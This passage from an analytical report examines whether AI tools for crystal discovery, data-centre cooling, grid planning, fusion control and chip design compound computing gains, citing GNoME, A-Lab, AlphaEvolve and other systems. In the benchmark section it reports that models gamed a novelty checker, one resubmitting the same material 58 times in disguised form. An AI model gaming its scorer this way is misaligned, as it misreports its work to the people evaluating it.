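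Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten crystals at random and matched every one to a known structure, usually after undoing an unlikely ordering of the atoms. Ten is a small sample, and if 12% of the crystals had entirely new structures, there would still be a 28% chance of picking none of them. But the result makes it unlikely that most of the crystals on the list have entirely new structures.

GNoME's list gives crystals' energies, but a low energy does not make a crystal useful. Merchant and colleagues picked out 528 possible lithium conductors for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri reply that these contain elements that usually break down at a battery's voltages, though they accept that GNoME's chemical formulas are credible and that the approach is sound.

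Google DeepMind responded, "We stand by all claims". It told 404 Media, for the article *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'*, that scientists had already made hundreds of the crystals and that GNoME puts different elements into known structures by design. This fairly answers part of the complaint about novelty, since a known structure with new elements can have useful new properties, but it does not address the point about disorder.

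Later work has strengthened that point. *Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws* tested what happens when similar atoms in a crystal swap places. In real crystals this cost a median of 0.036 eV per atom, but in GNoME's it cost only 0.0001. In 18 of 23 GNoME crystals, the arrangements would be interchangeable below room temperature, so the predicted pattern would not survive. (The 23 were suspicious to begin with, because they had failed an earlier plausibility check, so the share in the whole database may be much lower.)

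### A-Lab's 43 compounds

On the day the GNoME paper came out, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described A-Lab, a robotic laboratory for making predicted compounds. The team took A-Lab's targets from the Materials Project and only cross-checked them against Google DeepMind's data, although people often describe A-Lab as having made GNoME's crystals.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the A-Lab works. Models trained on published papers generate up to five recipes for each target material. Robots weigh and mix the powders, heat them in a furnace, grind up the product and scan it with X-rays. If no recipe turns more than half of the sample into the target, an active-learning program generates new recipes.

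A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days. It recorded which pairs of compounds reacted and what they formed, so it could skip recipes that would lead to a known dead end. The active-learning program found better recipes for nine targets, including six for which the first recipes had produced nothing. This loop includes real experiments, but it only improves the recipe for a given compound and doesn't identify which compounds are worth making.

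The original paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, and 43 after people reground and reheated some of the failures. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) re-examined all 43 and concluded that none was new.

The dispute is about how to read the X-ray scans. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks. To identify a sample, software calculates the pattern that an assumed crystal would produce and adjusts the details until it fits the measurement. A different crystal or a mixture might fit equally well, so a good fit does not prove the identification. Leeman and colleagues found that some of A-Lab's fits were very poor and that known compounds often explained the data better. About two thirds of the products were probably known, disordered compounds that A-Lab had mistaken for new, ordered ones.

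Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, published more data in December 2023 to show that A-Lab had made its targets. He agreed that a person could analyse the scans better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, according to Chemistry World (2024).

In *Author Correction* (2026), Szymanski and colleagues explain that the compounds were meant to be "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". After reanalysing the scans by hand, they now count 36 successes from 57 targets, with four inconclusive. They have also replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the original paper's title.

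In the correction, the A-Lab team therefore concedes the critics' main point, that A-Lab had not shown its compounds to be new. The number of targets A-Lab made is still unsettled, because the team counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call it a different material.

### An independent test

*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) is a better test of the databases. The team tried to make 34 three-element compounds that at least one of three public databases lists as stable or nearly stable. They melted the elements together with an electric arc and scanned the products with X-rays.

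| Result | Targets |
|---|---|
| Predicted ordered structure | 6 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| Disordered version of the prediction | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy | 1 |
| Separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Predicted structure absent, product unclear | 4 |

Only three targets were entirely new compounds with a predicted structure, a success rate of 9%. A fourth gave a new structure for a formula that chemists had listed in 1974. Ten targets each combined three elements that had no known three-element compound. These were the most speculative predictions and would have been the most valuable discoveries, but none of them formed as predicted.

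The 9% is not directly comparable with GNoME's 80%, because the targets did not come from GNoME's list and some might form by a slower method than arc melting. Success also varies greatly with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite one team that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a well-understood family, and another that made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. Still, predictions can have a high hit rate against DFT and a low one in the laboratory.

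Some of these failures look avoidable. A separate model that uses only the chemical formula had predicted a risk of disorder above 50% for nine of the ten targets that formed a disordered version, and 20% or less for all four new structures. But it would not have flagged most of the targets that separated into other compounds, because it gave them low risks.

### The field in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems generate crystal structures directly instead of filtering variations on known ones. Microsoft's MatterGen, for example, can propose crystals with a requested property, such as a certain stiffness. Its developers tested it by making one of its suggestions, TaCr₂O₆. The product was disordered, and chemists had already made the same material in 1971, according to Di Gianluca and colleagues.

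*Dis-GEN*, a model published in 2025, is trained on real crystals with mixed positions and can generate disordered ones. This deals with the critics' main objection, but *Atomistic Modeling of Chemical Disorder in Materials* (2026) finds that most searches still use idealised, ordered crystals.

Self-driving laboratories have done well at improving known types of material when they can measure the target property. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* describes one that varied ten parameters to make perovskite solar cells with efficiencies above 23%. These laboratories still need people. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's AutoLabs turns a researcher's goals into instructions for a robot, but Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that it needs an expert in the loop.

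The start-up Discovered Materials has also tested general language models, asking seven of them for electrical insulators that conduct heat well. Chipmakers want to stack memory directly on top of processors to shorten the distance data travels, but today's insulators trap too much heat. In *Material Discovery Bench*, the company reports that the models found more than 500 new candidates that met its targets in calculations. The models also had to explain how to make each candidate, but a reviewer found only one recipe plausible enough to try.

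Like AlphaEvolve, these models exploited weaknesses in the program that scored them. Claude Fable 5 submitted one material 58 times by describing it with larger and larger repeating units, so the novelty check did not recognise it as the same crystal.

CuspAI, a British company, has signed up Nvidia, Meta and more than 45 partners for a joint materials programme and confirmed a $450 million funding round, Dina (2026) reports in *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*. CuspAI and the chemicals company Kemira took six months to narrow 300 trillion possible molecules to 20 candidates for further testing, according to AEI (2026). Discovered Materials says its thermal materials match existing products, according to Evertiq's *US startup Discovered Materials closes 9 million seed round* (2026). But none of these companies has announced a product, and no crystal discovered by AI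 appears to be in a commercial chip, memory device, cooling system or battery yet.

### From a predicted crystal to more computing power

A predicted crystal has to pass through several stages before it can speed up a computer. The times below are rough because each comes from only one or two examples.

| Stage | Typical time | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the crystal and check it with DFT | hours to days | about 100 processor-hours per crystal |
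| Make a first sample | days to weeks | A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days |
| Establish what the sample is | weeks to years | A-Lab's correction came more than two years after its paper |
| Discover a use | years to decades | a known compound first used in lithium-ion batteries in 1996 |
| Develop it for mass production | about a decade | hafnium-based insulators in processors |
| Design and make the chip, then train a model on it | two to four years | the usual lag for new chips |

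A useful material can go unnoticed for a long time. Chemists already knew of the battery compound, but "no one had bothered to measure its voltage", Ceder told Scientific American. GNoME's list could make this problem worse because it adds hundreds of thousands of compounds whose properties nobody has measured.

Getting a new material into mass production is slow because a chip factory has to deposit it as a film a few atoms thick, evenly across a whole wafer, without damaging the layers underneath. The factory can't use a powder from a furnace. Chip researchers began serious work on hafnium-based insulators in the late 1990s, and Intel first sold processors containing them in 2007. Hafnium oxide was already a familiar compound, so a newly predicted one would probably take longer.

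The whole path therefore takes well over a decade, and GNoME speeds up only the first stage. By Amdahl's law, making that stage instant would save almost no time.

The eventual gain could still be very large. Discovered Materials estimates that stacking memory on processors would cut the energy needed to move each bit of data by a factor of 10 to 100. The company has an interest in a high estimate, but even a factor of two would be a larger gain than any layout tool has achieved. Rival chipmakers would probably benefit too, because materials suppliers usually sell to more than one of them.

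Such a gain would do little to speed up the search for the next material. Suppose a new insulator doubled the speed of computers, so that GNoME could check twice as many crystals. Laboratories already have 381,000 to choose from, and at A-Lab's pace it would take about 310 years to try to make them all. A hundred A-Labs could do it in about three years, but they would not have tested whether any of the crystals was useful in a chip.

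## Energy savings: cooling, grids and the power available for computing

A new setting on a cooling pump takes effect within minutes, whereas a new material takes more than a decade to reach a computer. Computers turn almost all of their electricity into heat, and data centres use additional electricity to run the pumps, fans and chillers that remove it. In 2016 the Google-owned laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) announced that its neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%.

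### How the cooling system learned

Good cooling settings are hard to find because the machines affect one another. Colder water, for example, lets the fans run more slowly but makes the chillers work harder, and the best balance changes with the weather. Data centres also differ, so settings that suit one may not suit another.

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that learned these effects from data already collected by thousands of sensors. One set of networks predicted the site's energy efficiency. Two more sets predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid settings that would push the equipment past its limits. Human operators then carried out its recommendations.

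The team tested the system on a live data centre by turning the recommendations on and off. The centre used 40% less energy for cooling with them on. The method is sound because the building and equipment stay the same, but the announcement showed only one typical day at one site. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised the claim for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

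Operators found the recommendations too much work to carry out by hand, so in 2018 DeepMind and Google let the system control the cooling directly. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how the system reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of different actions and sends the best of the safe ones to the data centre. A local control system checks them again before acting, and operators can take over at any time.

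DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane later published the details of a similar algorithm. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, trained several networks on the same data and treated their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. The system considers 100,000 possible actions at a time and discards any that would probably break a limit. It normally picks the action with the lowest value of

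predicted energy use + α × uncertainty

where α sets how cautious it is. Occasionally it experiments, and then it subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it.

Suppose the networks predict that setting A will use 500 kW, give or take 5, and setting B will use 495 kW, give or take 20. With α at 1, A scores 505 and B scores 515, so the system normally chooses A. When it experiments, A scores 495 and B scores 475, so it will probably try B. If B uses only 480 kW, the networks learn this when they retrain on the new data the next day.

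### Smaller savings at other sites

Luo and colleagues tested their system on a university's cooling plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. They alternated daily between the AI and Trane's existing controller, and cooling took about 9% less energy under the AI at one site and 13% less at the other. Offices and shops are harder to cool than a Google data centre because the demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside.

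Savings in data centres have also mostly been below 40%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a learned controller that saved 14–21% in a working data centre in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier method that cut cooling costs by just over 10% compared with manual settings. The review also criticises researchers for often reporting how well a model predicts energy use without measuring how much energy it saves.

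Jim Gao, who worked on both DeepMind systems, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI control for data centres. Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise* gives the DeepMind result as "up to 40% energy reduction", which makes the saving sound much larger than it was, because the 40% applied only to cooling energy. Newer entrants are still running trials. NTT Data and the air-conditioning maker Daikin planned to start one in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

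Many data-centre operators don't want AI running their equipment. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, which advises them, only 31% would let a well-trained AI adjust settings such as cooling temperatures, down from 35% a year earlier. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, suggest that few case studies are public because companies prefer to keep good results from competitors, and that this shortage is slowing adoption.

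### Power usage effectiveness and the ceiling

How much computing a cooling saving could make room for depends on how much of the site's electricity goes on cooling. The industry's standard measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power used by the site / power reaching the computers

Suppose a site has a fixed supply of 110 MW and a PUE of 1.10. Its computers get 100 MW, and the other 10 MW is overhead. If all the overhead were cooling, a 40% cut would lower the PUE to 1.06. The same supply could then run 110 / 1.06 ≈ 103.8 MW of computers, or 3.8% more. Removing the overhead entirely would allow 110 MW of computers, or 10% more, which is the most that better cooling could achieve.

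The actual gain would be smaller, because overhead also includes losses in the electrical equipment. Evans and Gao report that the 40% cut in cooling energy reduced total overhead by 15%, so cooling must have been about 38% of the overhead at their test site. At a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead allows only 1.4% more computing.

The table shows the same calculation for other values of PUE. The industry average of 1.52 comes from the Uptime Institute's survey, which counts every site equally. Giving larger sites more weight lowers the average to 1.36, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026). The lowest value is a simulated result, not yet confirmed by experiment, for cooling hardware that NVIDIA (2026) is developing.

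| PUE | Overhead cut by 15% | Overhead cut by 40% | No overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 (average site) | 5.4% more computing | 15.9% | 52% |
| 1.36 (average weighted by size) | 4.1% | 11.8% | 36% |
| 1.10 | 1.4% | 3.8% | 10% |
| 1.03 (NVIDIA's simulation) | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3% |

Cooling software is therefore most valuable at older, less efficient sites, while companies training leading AI models mostly want new ones. If NVIDIA's hardware works as simulated, even perfect cooling software would save almost no energy at sites that use it.

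(A lower PUE isn't always better. If an operator switches off idle servers, the computers use less power but much of the overhead remains, so the PUE rises even though the site uses less electricity. Some sites also lower their PUE by evaporating more water.)

### A loop that runs out of room

DeepMind's controller improved with use. According to Gamble and Gao, its saving grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months, while its training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Winter weather may explain some of the increased saving, since they do not say whether they adjusted for it. But a system that experiments also produces data that would not otherwise exist, such as the result of trying setting B, so that part of the loop passes the deletion test.

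The improvement freed very little power for computing, though. If cooling makes up 38% of the overhead at a site with a PUE of 1.10, raising the cooling saving from 12% to 30% lets the same power supply run about 0.6% more computers. Eliminating cooling energy would let it run about 3.5% more than with no saving.

Extra computing power would not improve the controller much either. Luo and colleagues' networks took only 62 inputs, and a month of operation produced about 10,000 training examples, a tiny number by modern AI standards. The controller was short of data, and faster computers can't speed up data collection that depends on the weather. The return per cycle, *k*, from added computing power is therefore close to zero.

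Google's data centres had little overhead left to cut when DeepMind became involved. *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* lists the average PUE of Google's large data centres since 2008. It fell from 1.21 to 1.12 by the end of 2012, before DeepMind's involvement, and then stayed at 1.12 for almost five years. If every site had matched DeepMind's 2016 test, the average would have fallen to about 1.10, but it was still 1.12 more than a year after the announcement. By early 2026 it was 1.09. The whole improvement since 2016, which includes gains from new buildings and better equipment as well as AI, allows less than 3% more computing with the same power.

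Progress also slowed in the rest of the industry, which started from a worse position. In the Uptime Institute's surveys, the average PUE fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, so a fixed power supply could run 52% more computing. Over the next twelve years it fell to 1.52, which allowed another 9%. Donnellan and colleagues explain that operators made the cheap improvements first, such as letting the supply air run warmer. Since then, most of the progress has come from new buildings.

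Chips and software have more room to improve than cooling does. Huang and Patterson (2026) report in *AI infrastructure efficiency* that Google's Ironwood chips do five times as much useful arithmetic as TPU v5p chips, with 3.7 times less carbon per operation. Google also cut the emissions per operation of its older v5e chips by 43% in 15 months, mainly by keeping them busier. OpenAI's Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia chips in its benchmark, which is also a far larger gain than perfect cooling could give an efficient site.

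### When a saved watt becomes computing power

Saved power can run more computers only if the operator is already using its full supply and has more chips ready to plug in. Shortages of factories and memory can leave it without those chips, in which case the saving only lowers its electricity bill.

The timing of the saving also matters, because a site must be able to power its computers and cooling on the hottest days. A saving in winter may free electricity that no installed computer can use. At Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, the PUE was 1.22 in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.11 in the fourth. With a supply of 100 MW, such a site could run 82 MW of computers in the hot quarter and 90 MW in the cool one. If the operator installs only 82 MW, better cooling in the cool months adds no computing. One of Google's operators praised DeepMind's system for learning to use winter conditions,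 but that saves energy when spare power is easiest to find.

Even a reliable summer saving is hard to use in full. DeepMind's system returns control to the old rules if it breaks a safety limit or an operator switches it off. If the operator has added enough computers to use all the saved power, cooling under the old rules may then push the site's demand above its supply. A cautious operator would keep some of the saving in reserve or be ready to shut down some computers.

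Most operators in the Uptime Institute's survey have enough power for their near-term plans, so using less energy for cooling would mainly save them money. At a site with 100 MW of computers and a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead saves 1.5 MW. At an assumed price of $80 per megawatt-hour, that is about $1 million a year, which is trivial compared with the billions of dollars the site's AI chips would cost.

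Rapid expansion is making it harder for companies to find power for AI data centres. Gartner (2026) forecasts that the world's data centres will use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, 26% more than in 2025. Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in 2025, according to its *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*. At that rate, removing all the overhead from a fleet with a PUE of 1.09 would cover a little over three months of growth, and a 1.4% gain would cover about 16 days. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's AI infrastructure is growing faster than its data centres are becoming more efficient.

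Changing when a data centre uses power could free much more. Grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours, so they have spare capacity for much of the rest of the year. A data centre that agrees to cut back during those peak hours might get connected sooner, and if it stopped completely for 100 hours a year, it would lose only about 1% of its computing time. Emerald AI, which makes software for this, has demonstrated the approach at five commercial sites. NVIDIA's *Emerald AI* claims that it could immediately free 100 GW on existing US grids. That is more than the roughly 64 GW that all the world's data centres would draw on average under Gartner's forecast, so the claim needs much stronger evidence than five demonstrations.

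### AlphaEvolve and the electricity grid

Grid operators decide how much each power station should generate. Suppose a city needs 150 MW and a cheap power station could supply all of it, but the line from that station can carry only 100 MW. The other 50 MW has to come from a more expensive station nearby. A real grid has thousands of lines, operators cannot choose the path the electricity takes, and changing one station's output alters flows and voltages elsewhere. The AC optimal power flow problem is to find the cheapest safe plan under the full equations for alternating current.

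Exact methods can be slow, so researchers train neural networks to predict a solution. A prediction is feasible if it meets demand without breaking any of the grid's limits, and repairing an infeasible one takes a lot of further calculation. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AlphaEvolve had helped raise one such network's share of feasible solutions from 14% to over 88%.

This is a large improvement, but a feasible plan may not be cheap, and nearly 12% of the solutions could still break a limit. Google DeepMind reported no use on a live grid. Before relying on the network, an operator would have to test it on its own grid, including how it handles failures of lines and power stations. Better planning also adds no generating capacity. It might let existing lines carry more power to a data centre, but only where poor planning, rather than a shortage of lines or power stations,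 was limiting the supply.

### Controlling fusion plasma

Fusion power stations would add to the electricity supply. They would produce energy by joining light atomic nuclei in a plasma, a gas so hot that its electrons have separated from its atoms. A tokamak, the most common type of experimental reactor, holds the plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools and can damage the machine, so a controller has to keep adjusting the magnets.

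In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network in a simulator to control the plasma in a tokamak. They then used it on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and briefly kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Engineers usually design a set of separate controllers for each new shape, so a network that learns the whole task could save them a lot of work.

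TCV's plasmas last only a couple of seconds, and it generates no electricity. In 2025 Google DeepMind began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company building a larger tokamak called SPARC. SPARC is meant to show that a plasma can release more energy than it takes to heat it, but it will not supply a grid. The company planned to follow it with a power station in the early 2030s. That station will also need magnets and walls that survive years of use, a supply of fuel, and equipment to turn heat into electricity, which better plasma control does not provide.

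## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Better cooling leaves more electricity for computing, but extra computing does almost nothing to improve the cooling software. The other systems also have a *k* well below 1, for different reasons. The table compares them on the five questions that separate a one-time advantage from a compounding one. (I) marks entries that someone other than the developer measured or documented, (D) marks entries that the developer, a vendor or a customer reported, and (E) marks estimates from published figures.

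| System | Size of gain | What it improves | Time lag | Does the gain improve the tool? | Who else obtains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling controllers | 1.4% more computing at an efficient site (E) | power left for computers (D) | a day, through new data (D) | *k* near 0 from added computing (E) | any operator, through vendors (D) |
| Commercial optimizers | 11% more speed than default settings (D) | chip speed and power (D) | months through data, years through chips (E) | *k* about 0.007 from added computing (E) | all customers, including rivals (I) |
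| AlphaChip | none over Cadence's placer on public circuits (I) | wiring inside TPUs (D) | two to four years through chips (E) | mixed results from pre-training (I) | anyone, but without Google's TPU blocks (I) |
| AlphaEvolve | about 1.7% more effective compute (E) | scheduling and training time (D) | months (D) | *k* about 0.017 (E) | Google Cloud customers (D) |
| General models on Jalapeño | up to 1.3 times the work per watt (E) | circuits and kernels (D) | days for kernels (D), years for circuits (E) | *k* about 0.024 (E) | OpenAI's users; similar help for AMD (D) |
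| GNoME | hit rate up from 6% to 80%, checked by DFT (D) | predictions of stable crystals (D) | over a decade through chips (E) | yes, inside the computer (D) | anyone, since the list is public (I) |

Only one entry in the "size of gain" column is an independent measurement, and it is the least favorable of the six. Shan and colleagues watched Jalapeño's benchmark runs, but those runs measured the whole chip, not AI's contribution to its design. Nobody has measured *k* for any of these systems.

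The last column contains little that an owner can keep exclusive. Even AlphaEvolve, which Google at first kept to itself, soon had open-source counterparts. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve.

### Three groups

Better cooling gives a one-time gain with a ceiling. DeepMind's controller saved more energy as it learned from its own experiments, but at a site with a PUE of 1.10, even a perfect controller could make room for at most 10% more computing. By contrast, Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could still improve about a hundredfold within the current approach, and about a millionfold before it reached physical limits.

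Commercial optimizers and AlphaChip are reusable tools whose output does not measurably improve them. DSO.ai is harder to classify than AlphaChip because the results of old searches can help new ones. It would belong with the closed loops if Synopsys showed that this effect was substantial, which it could test by running the same search with and without its records of past projects. Until then, the only feedback anyone can estimate comes through faster computers, and it is tiny.

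For AlphaChip, even the first gain is in doubt. It doesn't seem to lack computing power, either. Cheng and colleagues estimate that their AlphaChip setup costs about $33 an hour to rent and their annealing setup about $3. At those rates, fine-tuning AlphaChip on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot design cost about $2,100, while annealing cost $36 and produced a layout with less wire. If Google published evidence that each generation of TPU layouts made the next generation better, AlphaChip would move to another group.

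AlphaEvolve and the general models that work on chips form closed loops with a small return. These systems run on the things they improve, so there is clearly a path back to the tool. AlphaEvolve is the clearer case because, according to Novikov and colleagues, it has already sped up the training of the models it runs on. Google measured the gains itself, but *k* is only an estimate.

Jalapeño has barely begun to contribute to further capability, and TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* (2026) projects that volume production won't ramp up until 2027. Jalapeño can't help OpenAI's models design anything until they run on large numbers of the chips. It belongs in this group because the path from the chip to further capability is short and OpenAI controls most of it, but any gain is still only forecast.

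Materials discovery does not fit any of the groups well, because its place depends on which capability is measured. GNoME's ability to predict what DFT will calculate compounded strongly for six rounds and then approached its ceiling. There is no good evidence that the later rounds were better than the earlier ones at finding materials that people can make and use. The loop from new materials to better computers has such a long lag that it has not yet been completed once. Davidson and colleagues suggest that basic materials science could count as a separate feedback loop for this reason. They also think it contributes less to chip progress than chip design does.

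### How the gains compare with ordinary progress

AI hardware improves quickly with or without any one of these tools. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. The computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Leading hardware does 40% more work per watt each year (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, of which better algorithms account for a factor of about 3.

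A useful way to compare a one-time gain with a yearly trend is to ask how long the trend takes to produce the same gain:

days = 365 × ln(1 + gain) / ln(yearly factor)

For a chip that is 3% faster at the same price, this is 365 × ln 1.03 / ln 1.49, or 27 days.

| Gain | Size | Trend | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, if it made a TPU 3% faster | 3% | performance per dollar, 1.49× a year | 27 days |
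| AMD's best block, if the whole GPU had gained as much | 14% | performance per dollar, 1.49× | 4 months |
| Better cooling at a PUE of 1.10 | 1.4% | work per watt, 1.4× | 15 days |
| Jalapeño's AI-improved circuits | 6% | work per watt, 1.4× | 2 months |
| Jalapeño's AI-written kernels | 25% | cost of running models, 3× from algorithms | 2 to 3 months |
| AlphaEvolve's kernel for Gemini | 1% | training compute, 5× | 2 days |

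Most of these estimates of the gains are generous. The first two assume that a gain in one part of a chip carries over to the whole, and the two Jalapeño figures are the rough estimates from its benchmark results. Even so, none of the gains amounts to half a year of ordinary progress. The general models produced the largest gains, partly because they worked on a new chip and new software, which had more left to improve.

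Training efficiency improves even faster, though the rate is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold a year as a best guess, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. A discovery that cut the arithmetic in training by 1% would match about a day and a half of progress at the tenfold rate, or about five days at the twofold rate. Much of that progress may come from better training data, which none of the six systems supplies, and from a few methods that save more as training runs get larger.

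### Adding to the trend or keeping it up

Epoch AI calculates the 49% from the peak speeds on chips' specification sheets. Kernels, job scheduling and cooling do not change those figures, so AI-made gains in these areas can be added to the chip trend. If a better layout or a smaller multiplier raises a chip's peak speed or lowers its price, the 49% already includes that gain, and adding it would count it twice.

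Gains already counted in the trend could still have made it steeper, and Epoch AI's price data allow a rough check. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in 2025, delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 did at its launch in 2016. Over nine years that is a factor of 37^(1/9) ≈ 1.49 a year. The rate since 2023 is the same, although AI design tools came into wide use in the middle of the nine-year period.

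This is a weak test because it rests on two chips and the 90% interval for the recent rate runs from 36% to 66%. If AI tools made each two-year generation of chips 3% better, the yearly rate would rise only from 49% to about 51%, too small a change to detect in these data. Comparing individual chips doesn't help much either. By Epoch AI's figures, Google's Trillium, which contains 25 AlphaChip layouts, offers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300. But Epoch AI prices Trillium at what Google pays its suppliers and the GB300 at what Nvidia charges its customers, so the gap includes Nvidia's profit.

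AI design tools are most likely part of how the industry keeps up the trend. Sustaining the pace of Moore's law has taken more and more research, and chip companies have always met part of that need with better software. DSO.ai and AlphaChip continue this pattern. Whether a gain speeds up the trend or only keeps it from slowing makes no difference to compounding, because *k* depends on what would have happened without the gain. The distinction matters a lot for forecasting, though, because if the trend already relies on better tools every year, the arrival of another one is no reason to expect a sudden jump.

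### Which claims held up

The claims that have held up best came from comparing a tool with the method it replaced in the same working system. Google tested AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule this way, as Luo and colleagues did with their cooling controller. DeepMind's 40% cooling result came from a similar comparison, but the published test covered only one site on one day.

AlphaChip and GNoME both had problems with their baselines. AlphaChip was originally compared with a weaker form of simulated annealing than the one that later beat it on most public test cases. GNoME's crystals counted as new if they were missing from databases of ordered crystals, so an artificially ordered version of a known compound could count as a discovery.

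Both systems also learned from a proxy for what their developers wanted. AlphaChip lowered its proxy cost, which barely predicts a good layout's total delay. GNoME learned to predict DFT energies, which can be a poor guide to what forms in a laboratory. Proxies are hard to avoid when the real test takes hours or weeks. They become a problem when developers report success on the proxy as success on the real goal, or when the system has improved so far that the proxy's errors are larger than the remaining gains.

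Private data made AlphaChip's results much harder to check than GNoME's or A-Lab's. Cheetham and Seshadri could inspect crystals of their choice from GNoME's list, and Leeman and colleagues could reanalyse the X-ray scans for all 43 of A-Lab's products. A-Lab's team corrected its paper within three years. The AlphaChip dispute is older but still open because nobody else can test the circuits on which Google says AlphaChip wins. Cheng and colleagues wrote that, as of November 2025, neither the data nor the code behind the original results was fully available.

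The newer chip claims have milder versions of the same problems. OpenAI's comparison divides each chip's speed by its rated power. Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, but its sustained power in OpenAI's tests was 550 watts or less. OpenAI gives no measured power for the Nvidia chips, so Jalapeño's true lead could be larger or smaller than the published one. OpenAI also reports a wider lead on its own frontier models, but outsiders cannot check the internal tests behind that result.

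Some claims become broader when other people repeat them. OpenAI reported improvements of up to 14% in important blocks of AMD's graphics processor, but the headline *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) applies the figure to the whole design. Phaidra's "up to 40% energy reduction" similarly omits the word "cooling" before "energy". A reader who took both claims at face value would overestimate AI's contribution several times over.

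### What a rising return would look like

Growing gains alone would not show that *k* is rising, since a company might have assigned more engineers or found an easier problem. To show that, someone would have to run the deletion test as an experiment, with a control run that lacks the earlier gain.

Suppose a tool's first round makes training 2% cheaper. In the second round, it finds a 2.1% saving with the first gain in place and a 2.0% saving in a control run without it. The first gain has added 0.1 points, so *k* is 0.1/2, or 0.05. In the third round, it finds 2.6% with the second gain and 2.2% without, so *k* is 0.4/2.1, or about 0.19, which would be a rising return. The totals alone (2%, 2.1%, 2.6%) wouldn't show how much the earlier gains contributed.

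For AlphaEvolve at present, the difference between the two runs would be about 0.03 percentage points, and ordinary variation between searches would probably hide it. If *k* rose to 0.2, the difference would be about 0.3 points, which repeated searches might well reveal. Google could rerun old problems with less computing power and older Gemini models and see how far the results fell, so it would not need to train a second Gemini without the faster kernel. The difficult step would be working out how much of the newer models' advantage came from AlphaEvolve.

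A second generation of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is well into development, and a third is taking shape. For each generation, OpenAI could publish the engineers' version of a circuit alongside the version its models produced, with both measured after routing. If the AI contribution grew with each generation, that would show that the models were getting better at chip design. To show feedback, OpenAI would also need to estimate how much worse the models would have been without the previous chip.

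Without such tests, outsiders can only look at trends. If chip performance per dollar grew by well over 66% a year for several generations, while spending on hardware research grew no faster than before, that would be hard to explain without some strong new source of progress. A single year of such growth would prove little. For example, chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, largely because buyers had moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

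## From better chips to better general AI: compute as the channel

Google trains Gemini on chips that AlphaChip helped lay out, although Gemini has nothing to do with macro placement. A faster chip speeds up almost any program written for it. Compute fungibility is the degree to which an owner can use computing power gained in one way for any other purpose, such as training general AI.

Most gains in narrow AI do little to improve other AI systems. If a company improves its chess program, the program wins more games, but nothing else the company runs gets faster. The ideas behind the program may spread, as when AlphaGo's success led to work on DSO.ai, but engineers then have to build a new system. GNoME's predictions also do little for other AI systems, at least until someone finds a crystal that improves a chip.

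### What extra computing power buys

More computing power makes a general model better, but by less and less. From Epoch AI's data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rises by

6.5 × ln(1 + extra training compute)

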